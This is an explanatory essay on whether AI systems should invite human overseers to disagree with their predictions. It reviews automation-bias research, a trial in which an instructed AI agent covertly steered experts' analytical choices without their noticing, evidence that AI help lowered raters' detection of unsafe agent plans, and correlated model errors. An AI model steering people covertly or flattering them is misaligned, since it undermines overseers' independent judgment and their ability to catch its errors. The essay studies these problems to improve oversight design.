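# Should an AI invite its overseers to disagree with its predictions?

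## How far people defer to AI predictions, and how this is measured

Many organisations now use AI systems to make predictions that a person, the overseer, checks and can accept, change or reject. A model scores a scan, flags a payment as fraud or judges whether another AI's plan is safe, and the overseer decides what happens next. This protects against the AI's mistakes only if the overseer notices them, and experiments going back decades suggest that people often do not.

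Some designers want the AI to invite disagreement. An invitation to disagree is anything an AI does on purpose to make the overseer consider that its prediction may be wrong, such as listing rival answers, marking the cases where it is unsure, or withholding its prediction until the overseer has made one. Other designers prefer a plain estimate with an honest statement of confidence, because every invitation takes time and some will lead people to abandon right answers. Choosing between these designs requires knowing how strongly people defer now and how to tell whether a new design has helped.

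A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, may see a faint irregularity near the edge of the tissue after software has predicted that there is no cancer. The radiologist then has to decide whether to call the patient back for further tests, without yet knowing whether the software is right.

### Four outcomes and a formula

The software is either right or wrong, and the radiologist either accepts its prediction or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes.

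| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, as when a radiologist accepts a mistaken all-clear and the patient goes home with an undetected tumour. Underreliance means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, as when the radiologist overrides a correct all-clear and a healthy patient comes back for needless tests. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that appropriate reliance depends on telling good advice from bad case by case. A radiologist does not achieve this just by becoming more suspicious of everything the software says.

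Error recovery is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the overseer replaces with the right one. If only two answers are possible, rejecting the wrong one is enough. With more possible answers, such as twenty diseases in a diagnosis, the overseer can replace one wrong answer with another, so error recovery is a stricter test than counting rejections.

Many predictions are numbers, and people can follow a number part of the way. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

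weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 20%, learns that the software's estimate is 60%, and settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 30 / 40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it fully. The weight is above 1 if the person overshoots the advice, below 0 if they move away from it, and undefined if their first estimate already equals the advice. For comparison, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites older research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser. Averaging the two estimates, a weight of 0.5, would have made them more accurate.

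The formula needs a first estimate, so the experimenter has to ask for one before showing the advice. Most research on appropriate reliance uses a similar procedure, which Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. But committing to an answer first may make people less influenced by the advice. If so, laboratory figures could understate how much people defer when they see the AI's answer straight away, as most do at work.

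Asking overseers how much they trust a system is not enough to measure how much they rely on it, because trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour, and the two can differ. A person may distrust a tool but have to use it anyway, or trust it because it happens to share their opinions.

The rate at which overseers agree with an AI measures behaviour, but it mixes good acceptances with bad ones. Suppose the software is right on 90 images out of 100. One radiologist overrules only the ten wrong predictions. Another overrules ten predictions at random, which on average catches one wrong prediction and rejects nine right ones. Both agree with the software 90% of the time. If a new screen design lowered agreement from 100% to 90%, the hospital could not tell from that figure whether its radiologists were catching errors or overruling the software at random. It would need to know the true diagnoses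 and count acceptances separately for right and wrong predictions. It would also need some record of what the radiologists would have decided alone, since people often agree with an AI only because they had already reached the same answer.

### Automation bias before language models

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence. Researchers studied it in aviation long before language models existed, and they distinguished two kinds of error. A pilot makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automation raised no alert, and a commission error by following an automated recommendation that the instruments contradict. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work from 2000 in which people who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer commission errors.

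Studies in medicine found similar results, and experience did not reliably protect people from deferring too much. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammography readers interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six is a small group, but the direction of the result makes sense because the best readers find the most cancers unaided, so they have the most to lose when they rely on software that misses them.

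People defer partly because of anchoring, in which a number or answer they have already seen pulls their later judgment toward it. The Transmitter also describes a study that gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listing price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgment.

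### Professionals working with an AI agent

In October 2026, a randomised trial from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a similar gap between influence and awareness. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with identifying causes. At the time, there was little evidence on people working in their own field. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 had used novices.

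Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, analysing data about a fictional farming cooperative. The task was to estimate what an advisory programme had done for the farms and then to recommend either rolling it out or discontinuing it. Four analytical decisions came before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, a blog post on the trial, lists the options:

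- measure success as crop yield per hectare, or as yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels, or by difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed over time;
- assess the whole membership, or only the farms enrolled in the programme;
- weight farms by how much they produce, or count each farm equally.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each pair. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip selected one option, and hidden instructions told the agent to argue for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report on a German site about AI, adds that the instructions required the agent to stay honest, not falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

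Because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, its influence can be measured without an answer key. An agent with no influence would match people's choices about 50% of the time, since the coin would land on the option they would have chosen alone in half of cases. Herdağdelen and colleagues found a match of 86% on the four analytical decisions. This means participants chose a given option roughly 86% of the time when the agent leant towards it and 14% when it leant the other way, a difference of 72 percentage points.

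The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and uncertain. Its p-value was 0.069, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, which means that a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the lean made no difference. Each of the 50 participants made only one recommendation, so the trial had little power to detect a modest effect. The leans may instead have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That is plausible, since the choice of measure and method shapes the estimate, and an analyst who accepts the estimate will largely base the recommendation on it.

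The agent overturned some participants' opinions and supplied opinions to others who had none. According to KIberblick, participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases in which the agent then opposed them, and Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect of the agent's lean on switching at 53 points. More often, the agent voiced its preference before the participant had taken a position. This happened in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

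Afterwards the participants could recall most of their decisions accurately. But when the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of them suspected that the agent's preferences had been fixed in advance, and those who had followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. A manager who read these justifications would have had little chance of spotting the agent's part in them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), by the same researchers, notes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

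The trial shows that participants deferred to the agent, but it cannot show that they relied on it too much, because none of the decisions had a right answer and so none fits the table of four outcomes. A participant with no strong view on weighting by production loses little by taking a defensible suggestion. The problem would arise when many analysts do the same. Without an assigned lean, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If a hundred analysts work with that agent and defer as these participants did, their analyses will share most of their assumptions while looking independent.

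The design also has weaknesses. The agent was instructed to argue for one side and seldom explained why a competent colleague might choose the other, so the 86% may overstate the influence of an agent that volunteers both cases. The study used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had two years of analytical experience or less; people working in their own field would presumably hold firmer views. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect of 72 points is too large for late registration to explain, but the borderline result on the final recommendation deserves more caution.

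### Advice that is wrong

Researchers can observe overreliance itself only if the questions have known answers and the AI gets some of them wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In five experiments published in July 2026, a total of 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in online text, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, tended to make them up. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as declining.

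This adds the option of withholding judgment, which the four outcomes leave out. In many jobs, that is sensible when an overseer neither accepts the AI's answer nor has a better one, since it sends the case to somebody else or prompts a further test. When people had access to the AI, they almost stopped withholding judgment.

| Experiment | People | How the AI's advice arrived | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Declined for money, no AI | Declined for money, with AI |
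|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | On request, pre-recorded | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | On request, pre-recorded | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, pre-recorded | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people who had the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right. They were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so the advice must have displaced some correct answers that people knew or could have worked out. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 75.9 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

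The last three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made financial sense only for someone more than 50% sure of being right. The incentives helped a little. In the second experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions with incentives and 5.44 without, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% with incentives. In the third experiment, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, incentives reduced the average number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53.

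The researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but it did not. Where money made people more willing to say "I don't know", the increase was similar with and without the AI, and most of the gap between the two conditions remained. In the fourth experiment, people playing for money with the AI's answer on screen got 14% of questions right, declined 7% and got 79% wrong, which implies a loss of about 6.5 cents a question. People playing for money without the AI lost less than one cent a question.

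Because nearly all the advice was wrong, participants had few chances to reject a right answer, so the experiments can measure overreliance but show almost nothing about underreliance. They also don't show how often people go wrong with a system that is usually right, where following the advice would be a reasonable habit. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as sharply with such a system. Participants also had only a few cents at stake on film trivia, and larger or reputational stakes might close more of the gap.

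The closest earlier work is by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, who in 2026 gave the name "cognitive surrender" to the habit of letting an AI's answer override one's own reasoning. As Marcoccia and colleagues describe the experiments, Shaw and Nave covertly varied whether the AI was accurate. Participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that wrong advice lowers accuracy and raises confidence, even when people are paid for accuracy. Unlike them, Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people withheld judgment.

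### Deference when the AI is right more often than not

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how people respond to a mix of right and wrong AI answers, as found in ordinary oversight. Complementarity means that human and AI together are more accurate than either alone. The study collected judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions of the kind an overseer of AI systems might face, such as whether a model is being deceptive or whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human verdict.

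Working unaided, the raters were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so an overseer could have corrected the model. Raters who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right on 61.7% of the questions. Overall accuracy barely changed because two effects nearly cancelled out. Human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right.

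A second form of help, in which Google's Gemini model split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the assistance may not have caused the drop. They also sorted the questions by the answers the models gave when working alone. These may differ from the suggestions raters saw on screen, so the 20.6% only approximates error recovery. Even so, the same pattern appeared with two models and two kinds of help, and on a task close to everyday AI oversight, in which raters judged whether an agent's detailed plan was safe. Unaided raters judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 84.9% with Gemini's help. Accuracy on the safe plans was higher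 with assistance, as one would expect if it had made raters more willing to approve plans in general.

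## The case for inviting disagreement

Advocates of inviting disagreement argue that human checking of an AI works only if overseers form their own judgments, and that many will not unless the design prompts them to.

### The value of independent judgment

Suppose mammography software is wrong on 10% of images. An attentive radiologist who catches half of the errors leaves 5% of images wrong. If the radiologist instead copies the software on 80% of images and checks the rest as carefully as before, the checked images contain only a fifth of the errors. The radiologist catches half of those, or 1% of all images, which leaves 9% wrong.

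remaining errors = AI error rate × (1 − catch rate × share of cases checked)

With these numbers, that is 10% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 9%. Training the radiologist to catch every error on the images they check would lower it only to 8%. Getting them to copy on 40% of images instead of 80%, with no improvement in skill, would lower it to 7%.

The example assumes that the radiologist copies right and wrong predictions equally often. A radiologist who copied mainly on easy images, where the software is seldom wrong, would lose less. But people also copy when the evidence in front of them points the other way. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, of Delft University of Technology, describe a 1992 experiment in which pilots handled a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so.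 Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

One objection is that independent judgment can be worse than the AI's. The example leaves out the correct predictions that an attentive radiologist would wrongly reject. If the radiologist rejected more than 5 of the 90 correct predictions in every hundred images, the review would do more harm than good, counting all errors equally. In the study by Shi and colleagues discussed in the previous section, unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, but the totals imply that Sonnet was right and the raters were wrong on 15.5%. Replacing Sonnet's answers with the raters' would therefore have lowered accuracy.

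Advocates can reply that an invitation is meant to help overseers decide case by case whether to trust the AI's judgment or their own, not to make them overrule the AI more often. Someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet and the raters would have been right on 78% of the questions. Nobody chooses that well, and even specialists find it hard. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue. On 67 occasions, they dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38.

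### Questions that leave something out

An answer can be correct for the question asked but wrong for the person who asked it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher checks that the agent's price matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, then tells the agent to buy the tickets. On arrival, the school owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

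The researchers call such an answer "task-valid" but not "user-valid" because it satisfies the request but not the needs of the person who made it. More capable agents would not remove the problem, since only the teacher knew the missing fact. A statement of confidence would not have helped much either. The agent could have been justifiably 99% sure of the price for state residents, but the teacher needed to learn that residency affected the price.

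The agent could have asked about residency before it started, which is probably the better design for a purchase that depends on one assumption. But a long analysis may involve dozens of assumptions, and a person who has to approve each one gains little from delegating the work. An agent could also learn its user's preferences over time, but there will always be circumstances it does not know about. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore propose that the agent finish the task and then show the main paths it did not take, with their outcomes. The agent must still choose which paths to show. If the note about residency is one of forty, the teacher may not read it, but picking the few that matter requires some of the knowledge the agent lacks.

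Turner, a practising data analyst, suggests that users take the simpler step of adding a standing instruction to their AI assistant's configuration file. The instruction would require the assistant to state its analytical choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why those choices fit the research question and how different choices might change the conclusions.

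### When many teams use one model

The harm from copying grows when many overseers copy the same system. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's trial with professional analysts, says the researchers warn that teams using the same model with the same default preferences could produce a "false consensus". The teams would agree only because they had all adopted the model's preferences. According to the report, the researchers also worry about the independence of AI safety reviews, and they recommend that agents present the best arguments on both sides or ask for the user's position first.

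Agreement is good evidence only if the parties would otherwise make different mistakes. As Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, explains, the average of many forecasts tends to beat individual forecasters because independent errors cancel out, while shared errors do not. A standard formula converts a group of forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

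Here N is the size of the group and ρ is the average correlation between members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model. Ten such agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

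Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make similar errors. Spiro put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. These models are old, but newer work also finds shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350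 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

However, AI agents built on the same model do not always choose the same method. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a dataset that 73 human teams had already used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Over 20 runs each, OpenAI's Codex used methods as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) also found that AI analysts do not converge on one best solution. How far the false-consensus argument applies therefore probably depends on the task.

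However, the reader may not see the variety in the analysis. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it reported support rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. An overseer who read only the conclusions would have seen nearly all the runs agree.

It is also unclear how much of the models' shared error passes to people. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found no detectable pull towards the models' forecasts after accounting for the general movement towards the truth. This is weak evidence that people don't absorb the models' errors, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its "after" forecasts began two months after the launch. Metaculus forecasters were also far more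 accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

Inviting disagreement would restore some independence if it led each team to choose based on its own data and purposes. It would help less if the same model gave every team the same list of alternatives and the list lacked the right answer. This is a reason to ask for each team's own view as well.

### Agency and responsibility

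In a philosophical argument about the overseer's role, Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows a system without checking evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which the person considers contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard the weak kind as negligence, but their main concern is the strong kind. In their example, a radiologist judges that a lung nodule is probably not benign because it has irregular, spiky edges and the patient has a long history of smoking. The software classifies the nodule as benign, and the radiologist discharges the patient because the software seems to have more authority.

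On this account, the radiologist has acted against their own belief and so not autonomously. The radiologist also cannot properly justify the decision. "The system is usually right" is a reason to trust the system in general, but it does not address the spiky edges or the smoking. Hospitals keep a person in the loop partly so that someone will answer for such details.

However, deferring to a better judge can be rational, and a radiologist who was unsure would not be acting against any firm belief. Jovchevski and colleagues accept both points but reply with an example. A loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few gig workers, but defers because the system has generally done well. They argue that low confidence does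 not excuse this, since the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system here. This reply works when the overseer has relevant information that the system lacks. In other cases, a patient might reasonably prefer an accurate diagnosis that the doctor cannot fully justify to a well-reasoned one that is wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two kinds of design. The first uses defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a conclusion. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the basis for the conclusion, and a rebutting defeater supports a conflicting conclusion. If mammography software gives an all-clear, a warning that the image is blurred would be an undercutting defeater, and a comparison with an earlier scan showing that a suspicious area has grown would be a rebutting one. They favour rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias, because these show the overseer the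 contrary evidence.

The other design is the reflection machine, a system that questions the user's decision. It might ask why the radiologist ruled out cancer, what else could explain the shadow, or whether the patient is unusual in some relevant way. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, describe a version that bases its questions on the data and the user's analysis, and gives no recommendation. A related approach, evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against several hypotheses without endorsing one. Holmberg and colleagues argue that when an AI recommends something and then defends it, as is usual, decision-makers can become passive supervisors of a finished analysis.

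Both designs have practical problems. Too many defeaters would overload overseers or teach them to click past the warnings, and there is no time for questions when a decision must be made in seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues concede this and limit their proposal to work that allows some time for thought. They suggest that unpredictable follow-up questions, adapted to each answer, would make it harder for overseers to respond without thinking. They also argue that a reflection machine is less likely to cause automation bias of its own, because it asks questions rather than asserting facts. That seems too optimistic, because questions also direct attention, and one about the left breast may distract a radiologist from a tumour in the right.

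### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns part of this concern into a legal duty. It applies to high-risk systems, including many medical devices and systems that screen job applicants or score credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

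The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Article 14 does not require an AI to invite disagreement, and it sets no target for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual. The experiments in the previous section suggest that this would achieve little, since estate agents denied an influence that plainly affected them and analysts repeated an AI agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For these systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts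 on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule applies the independence argument, although two people who have both seen the system's match may still make the same error as the system.

### Asking for a challenge without giving in to it

An AI can invite disagreement without adopting the overseer's view. Suppose the software puts the chance of cancer at 4% and asks the radiologist to look again at one edge of the image, which the radiologist finds suspicious. If the radiologist also has information the software lacked, such as a lump found during a physical examination, the estimate should rise. If the radiologist's doubt rests only on pixels the software has already analysed, the estimate may reasonably stay near 4%, because authority over the decision does not make the radiologist's opinion new evidence about the tumour. The radiologist can still call the patient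 back.

An AI that gave in to every challenge would also be useless as a check on the overseer, because it would agree whether or not the overseer was right. Several laboratories warn against this kind of flattery in their published guidelines for their models.

Disagreement can also be useful when neither side is entirely right. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Medical guidelines do not settle the matter. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, and the doctor has heard the patient describe bad experiences with blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues argue that the doctor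 should not automatically defer, overrule the system or call in a colleague, since each side may be partly right and the conflict can reveal what the decision depends on. This requires that the system not withdraw its recommendation just because the doctor objects.

### Whether anyone takes up the invitation

The main doubt about all these proposals is that overseers may not object even when invited to. People in the film-trivia experiments could always answer "I don't know", but they almost never did when AI advice was available. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues stayed close to the choices the AI had already made, and rarely proposed a specific alternative analysis when asked what they would try next. An AI that says "let me know if you disagree" is relying on people to think of objections, which they tend not to do.

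Workplaces can also undermine a system's on-screen invitation to disagree. Jovchevski and colleagues point to organisations that demand a lengthy justification from anyone who departs from a system's recommendation, but none from those who follow it. They cite work on NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. That work found that doctors who prescribe against the system's advice risk getting a reputation for overprescribing and even losing their licence.

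A randomised experiment could test the doubt. Overseers would check a realistic mix of right and wrong predictions, with known answers, in their own field. Some would see only the prediction, some would also see a general invitation to disagree, and others would see the prediction with a specific rival answer or piece of contrary evidence. The researchers would record how often overseers took up the invitation, and whether they still did so after several weeks.

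They would also have to count the right predictions that people abandoned. In the mammography example, a radiologist who copies the software on 80% of images corrects one of its ten errors in every hundred. If an invitation to disagree raised the number of corrections to four, it would prevent three more errors, but abandoning three of the ninety right predictions would cancel that gain.

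## The case for a plain estimate with its confidence

Under the opposing design, the radiologist would see only one line, such as a 4% chance of cancer. Its supporters argue that this number should already reflect everything the AI has found in the image. If the estimate is calibrated, meaning that cancer turns up in about 4 of every 100 images rated at 4%, the radiologist can weigh it against their own reading, and a prompt to reconsider adds work without adding evidence. The prompt could also lead the radiologist to reject a right answer, and a good system gives many more right answers than wrong ones.

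### When overriding the AI pays

Let *a* be the share of the AI's predictions that are right, *g* the share of those right predictions that the overseer accepts, and *r* the error recovery on the wrong ones. Then:

final accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × r

Someone who accepts everything has g = 1 and r = 0, so their accuracy is simply *a*. An invitation to disagree improves on this only if the overseer recovers more wrong answers, (1 − a) × r, than they lose right ones, a × (1 − g). Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

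r / (1 − g) > a / (1 − a)

The left side is how many times more likely the overseer is to correct a wrong prediction than to abandon a right one. The right side is the number of right predictions for every wrong one. It is 1.5 for an AI that is right 60% of the time and 9 for one that is right 90% of the time, so the overseer has to be more discerning when the AI is more accurate.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both rates among students answering questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The 20 students who saw the AI's answer with an AI-written explanation did best. They accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, so they were 0.475 / 0.108 = 4.4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. The AI was right on 60% of the questions,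 and the students' final accuracy was 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 72.5%, which is 12.5 points higher. With a more accurate AI, the same two rates would produce a smaller gain and eventually a loss.

| AI accuracy | Ratio needed | Final accuracy at the students' rates | Change from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 72.5% | +12.5 points |
| 75% | 3 | 78.8% | +3.8 points |
| 90% | 9 | 85.0% | −5.0 points |
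| 99% | 99 | 88.8% | −10.2 points |

The students would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right about 81% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and they still abandoned 10.8% of its right answers, they would have to recover 97% of its wrong ones to break even. An overseer who was less skilled at finding errors but more reserved, recovering only 20% of wrong answers and abandoning just 1% of right ones, would raise accuracy from 90% to 91.1%.

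These projections assume that *g* and *r* stay the same as the AI improves, which they probably would not. People who notice that a system is usually right may accept more of its answers, and the errors of a better system may be harder to spot. If acceptance of right answers rose to 95% and error recovery fell to 40%, final accuracy with a system that is right 90% of the time would be 89.5%, almost the same as the 90% from accepting every answer. The rates also come from a condition that added an explanation, not an explicit invitation to disagree.

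The two rates also tend to move together when the design changes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting all of the advice, but they scored 63.9% because they overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. The four screen designs changed how often people followed the AI, but did little to help them tell good advice from bad. Compared with the design that people followed most, the plainest one led them to override 8.4 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 9.6 points more of the right advice. That is a ratio of about 0.9, but when the AI is right 75% of the time, the ratio must be at least 3 for accuracy not to fall. None of these designs asked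 people to disagree, so a better invitation might improve the ratio, but its designers would have to show that it does.

A mathematical result also supports this case. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules for combining a person's predictions with an AI's, such as averaging their probabilities or following whichever is more confident. It proves that any rule that really draws on both will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two. A designer who knows how their errors are related can often do better, so the result does not mean that combining predictions usually fails. The theorem makes an exception for an arrangement in which one party only corrects the other's obvious errors. This resembles the reserved overseer above, who accepts the software's reading unless, say, the scan belongs to another patient.

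### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall. Let *M* be the cost of leaving a wrong prediction in place and *F* the cost of abandoning a right one. The condition becomes:

r / (1 − g) > a / (1 − a) × F / M

Suppose the software gives 1,000 all-clears, of which 990 are right and 10 miss a cancer. A radiologist checking them with the students' rates would find about five of the cancers and recall about 107 healthy patients. Accuracy would fall from 99% to 88.8%, but the check would still be worthwhile if missing a cancer were more than about 23 times as bad as recalling a healthy patient. Many patients would probably say it is at least that much worse.

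Supporters of the plain estimate can accept that some errors are worse than others and still see no need to invite disagreement. If a hospital regards a missed cancer as 24 times as bad as a needless recall, it should recall every patient whose chance of cancer is above 1 / (1 + 24), or 4%. Applying this fixed threshold to a calibrated estimate accounts for the difference in harm without anyone having to doubt the estimate.

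This works for cancers that the software rates at 4% or more, but not for those it rates at 0.1%. Even a perfectly calibrated system will give that lower rating to some patients who have the disease. Finding those cases requires a second look at the image or other evidence, such as a lump or an earlier scan.

### What people do with a calibrated probability

The best evidence for disclosing a plain number comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026), an economics paper. Participants judged whether factual statements were true, with help from a calibrated AI. The researchers estimated V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it a probability *x* of being true.

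The curve was convex, meaning it bends upwards. Suppose the AI rates some statements at 60% and an equal number at 90%. A vaguer system could call them all "probably true", which amounts to 75%. On a convex curve, people's accuracy at 75% is no higher than the average of their accuracy at 60% and at 90%, so blurring the estimates cannot improve their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people should see the exact estimate whenever they make the decision. Confident estimates led people to put in less effort, but the harm was too small to outweigh the value of the information. A "stoplight" with three levels did about as well as the exact number, so the advantage comes more from a clear signal than from numerical precision.

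People also followed the AI too little. When a calibrated system rates a statement 95% likely to be true, agreeing with it gives 95% accuracy, but participants did significantly worse than that on confident predictions. They gave about the right weight to the AI and too much to their own impressions. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) includes the abstract of an earlier experiment in which radiologists also gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. Encouraging either group to doubt the AI would seem to make this error worse.

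That is hard to reconcile with the film-trivia experiments, in which people accepted almost any answer the AI gave. Perhaps people defer to advice when they have no view of their own and discount it once they have formed one. If so, an invitation to disagree could help overseers who have not yet thought about the case and harm those who have.

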